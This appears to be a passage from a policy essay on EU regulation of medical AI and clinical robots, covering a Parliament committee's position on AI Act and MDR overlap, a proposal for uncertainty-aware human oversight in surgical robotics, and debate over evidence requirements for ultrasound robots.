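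On 3 December 2026, Parliament's public health committee adopted its position by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that members want to remove requirements that appear in both the AI Act and the MDR, and want the Commission to write rules tailored to medical AI. They also want rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices in hospitals. Some updates would no longer require full reassessment. The full Parliament was due to vote between 14 and 17 December, before negotiations with the Council. Until the text is final, manufacturers have to plan for Article 14 to apply in August 2028 and watch for changes.

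### A proposal from surgical robotics

Legal duties to oversee a robot depend on the overseer having useful information to look at. In *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* (*Frontiers in Robotics and AI*, 2026), Cho, Zou and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected this need. Surgeons keep full legal responsibility for an operation, yet often can't tell whether the robot has matched its map to the patient correctly. In the team's experiments, people judging how well X-ray images and 3D scans lined up did better than chance, but not well enough for reliable checking. Another group's automatic check failed in more than 6% of cases.

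Cho and colleagues propose three improvements. Robots should pass uncertainty from one part of the system to the others, so that a poor match between map and patient makes the arm move more cautiously and lowers confidence in the plan. They should warn of likely failures, for example by simulating a movement before making it. The amount of oversight should vary with the anatomy and the stage of the operation, with closer checks near a nerve than in the middle of a bone.

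If an ultrasound robot's force reading became doubtful, the robot could take smaller steps, lower its force limit and ask the nurse to look. But sharing a confidence signal creates a new common cause of failure. If the signal is wrongly high, the safeguards provided by the arm, the planner and the nurse all weaken at once. The safety case would have to account for that signal in β, the fraction of failures that have a common cause, and at least one layer should not depend on it.

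The proposal is a research agenda, and Cho and colleagues haven't tested the combined system. They point out that people behave differently when they believe a patient is at risk. A nurse's response time in a test with a mannequin may therefore be a poor guide to her response on a ward.

### The case for and against requiring more

The German Medical Association (2026) opposed moving medical devices out of the AI Act's main list, warning of legal uncertainty and reduced patient safety. If lawmakers went ahead, it wanted them to write the Act's high-risk requirements and hospitals' duties under Article 26 into the MDR. Those duties matter for clinical robots because a stop button is of little use unless the hospital has assigned someone to operate it.

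Manufacturers object to following two sets of rules. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) complains that industrial AI received an exemption but medical devices did not, and argues for a single route through device law. The objection has some merit, because a second risk file doesn't reduce how hard the probe presses, and small companies have to pay for it. Calea Europeană notes that small and medium-sized firms make up most of the industry, and that members of Parliament had already linked problems with the device rules to shortages in 2024.

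Requiring 30,000 scans before release would be even worse. No small company could afford it, and patients would keep having manual scans, which need no safety case even though clinicians sometimes press much harder than the robots do.

However, a faulty software update can reach every hospital in the same week, whereas a sonographer who presses too hard hurts one patient at a time and usually finds out. That is a good reason to require more evidence from a robot than from a person, and to stagger the robot's release. Ten hospitals scanning at Düsseldorf's rate would reach 30,000 scans in about 17 months, and a regulator could require the manufacturer to report peak forces and injuries at set points along the way.

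The strongest case is for requirements that current approval routes don't clearly impose and that take little effort to meet. A manufacturer could publish the maximum force for each part of the body, the slowest retreat measured in testing, and the faults that disable more than one safety layer. ROPCA could publish ARTHUR's force limits in a single line.
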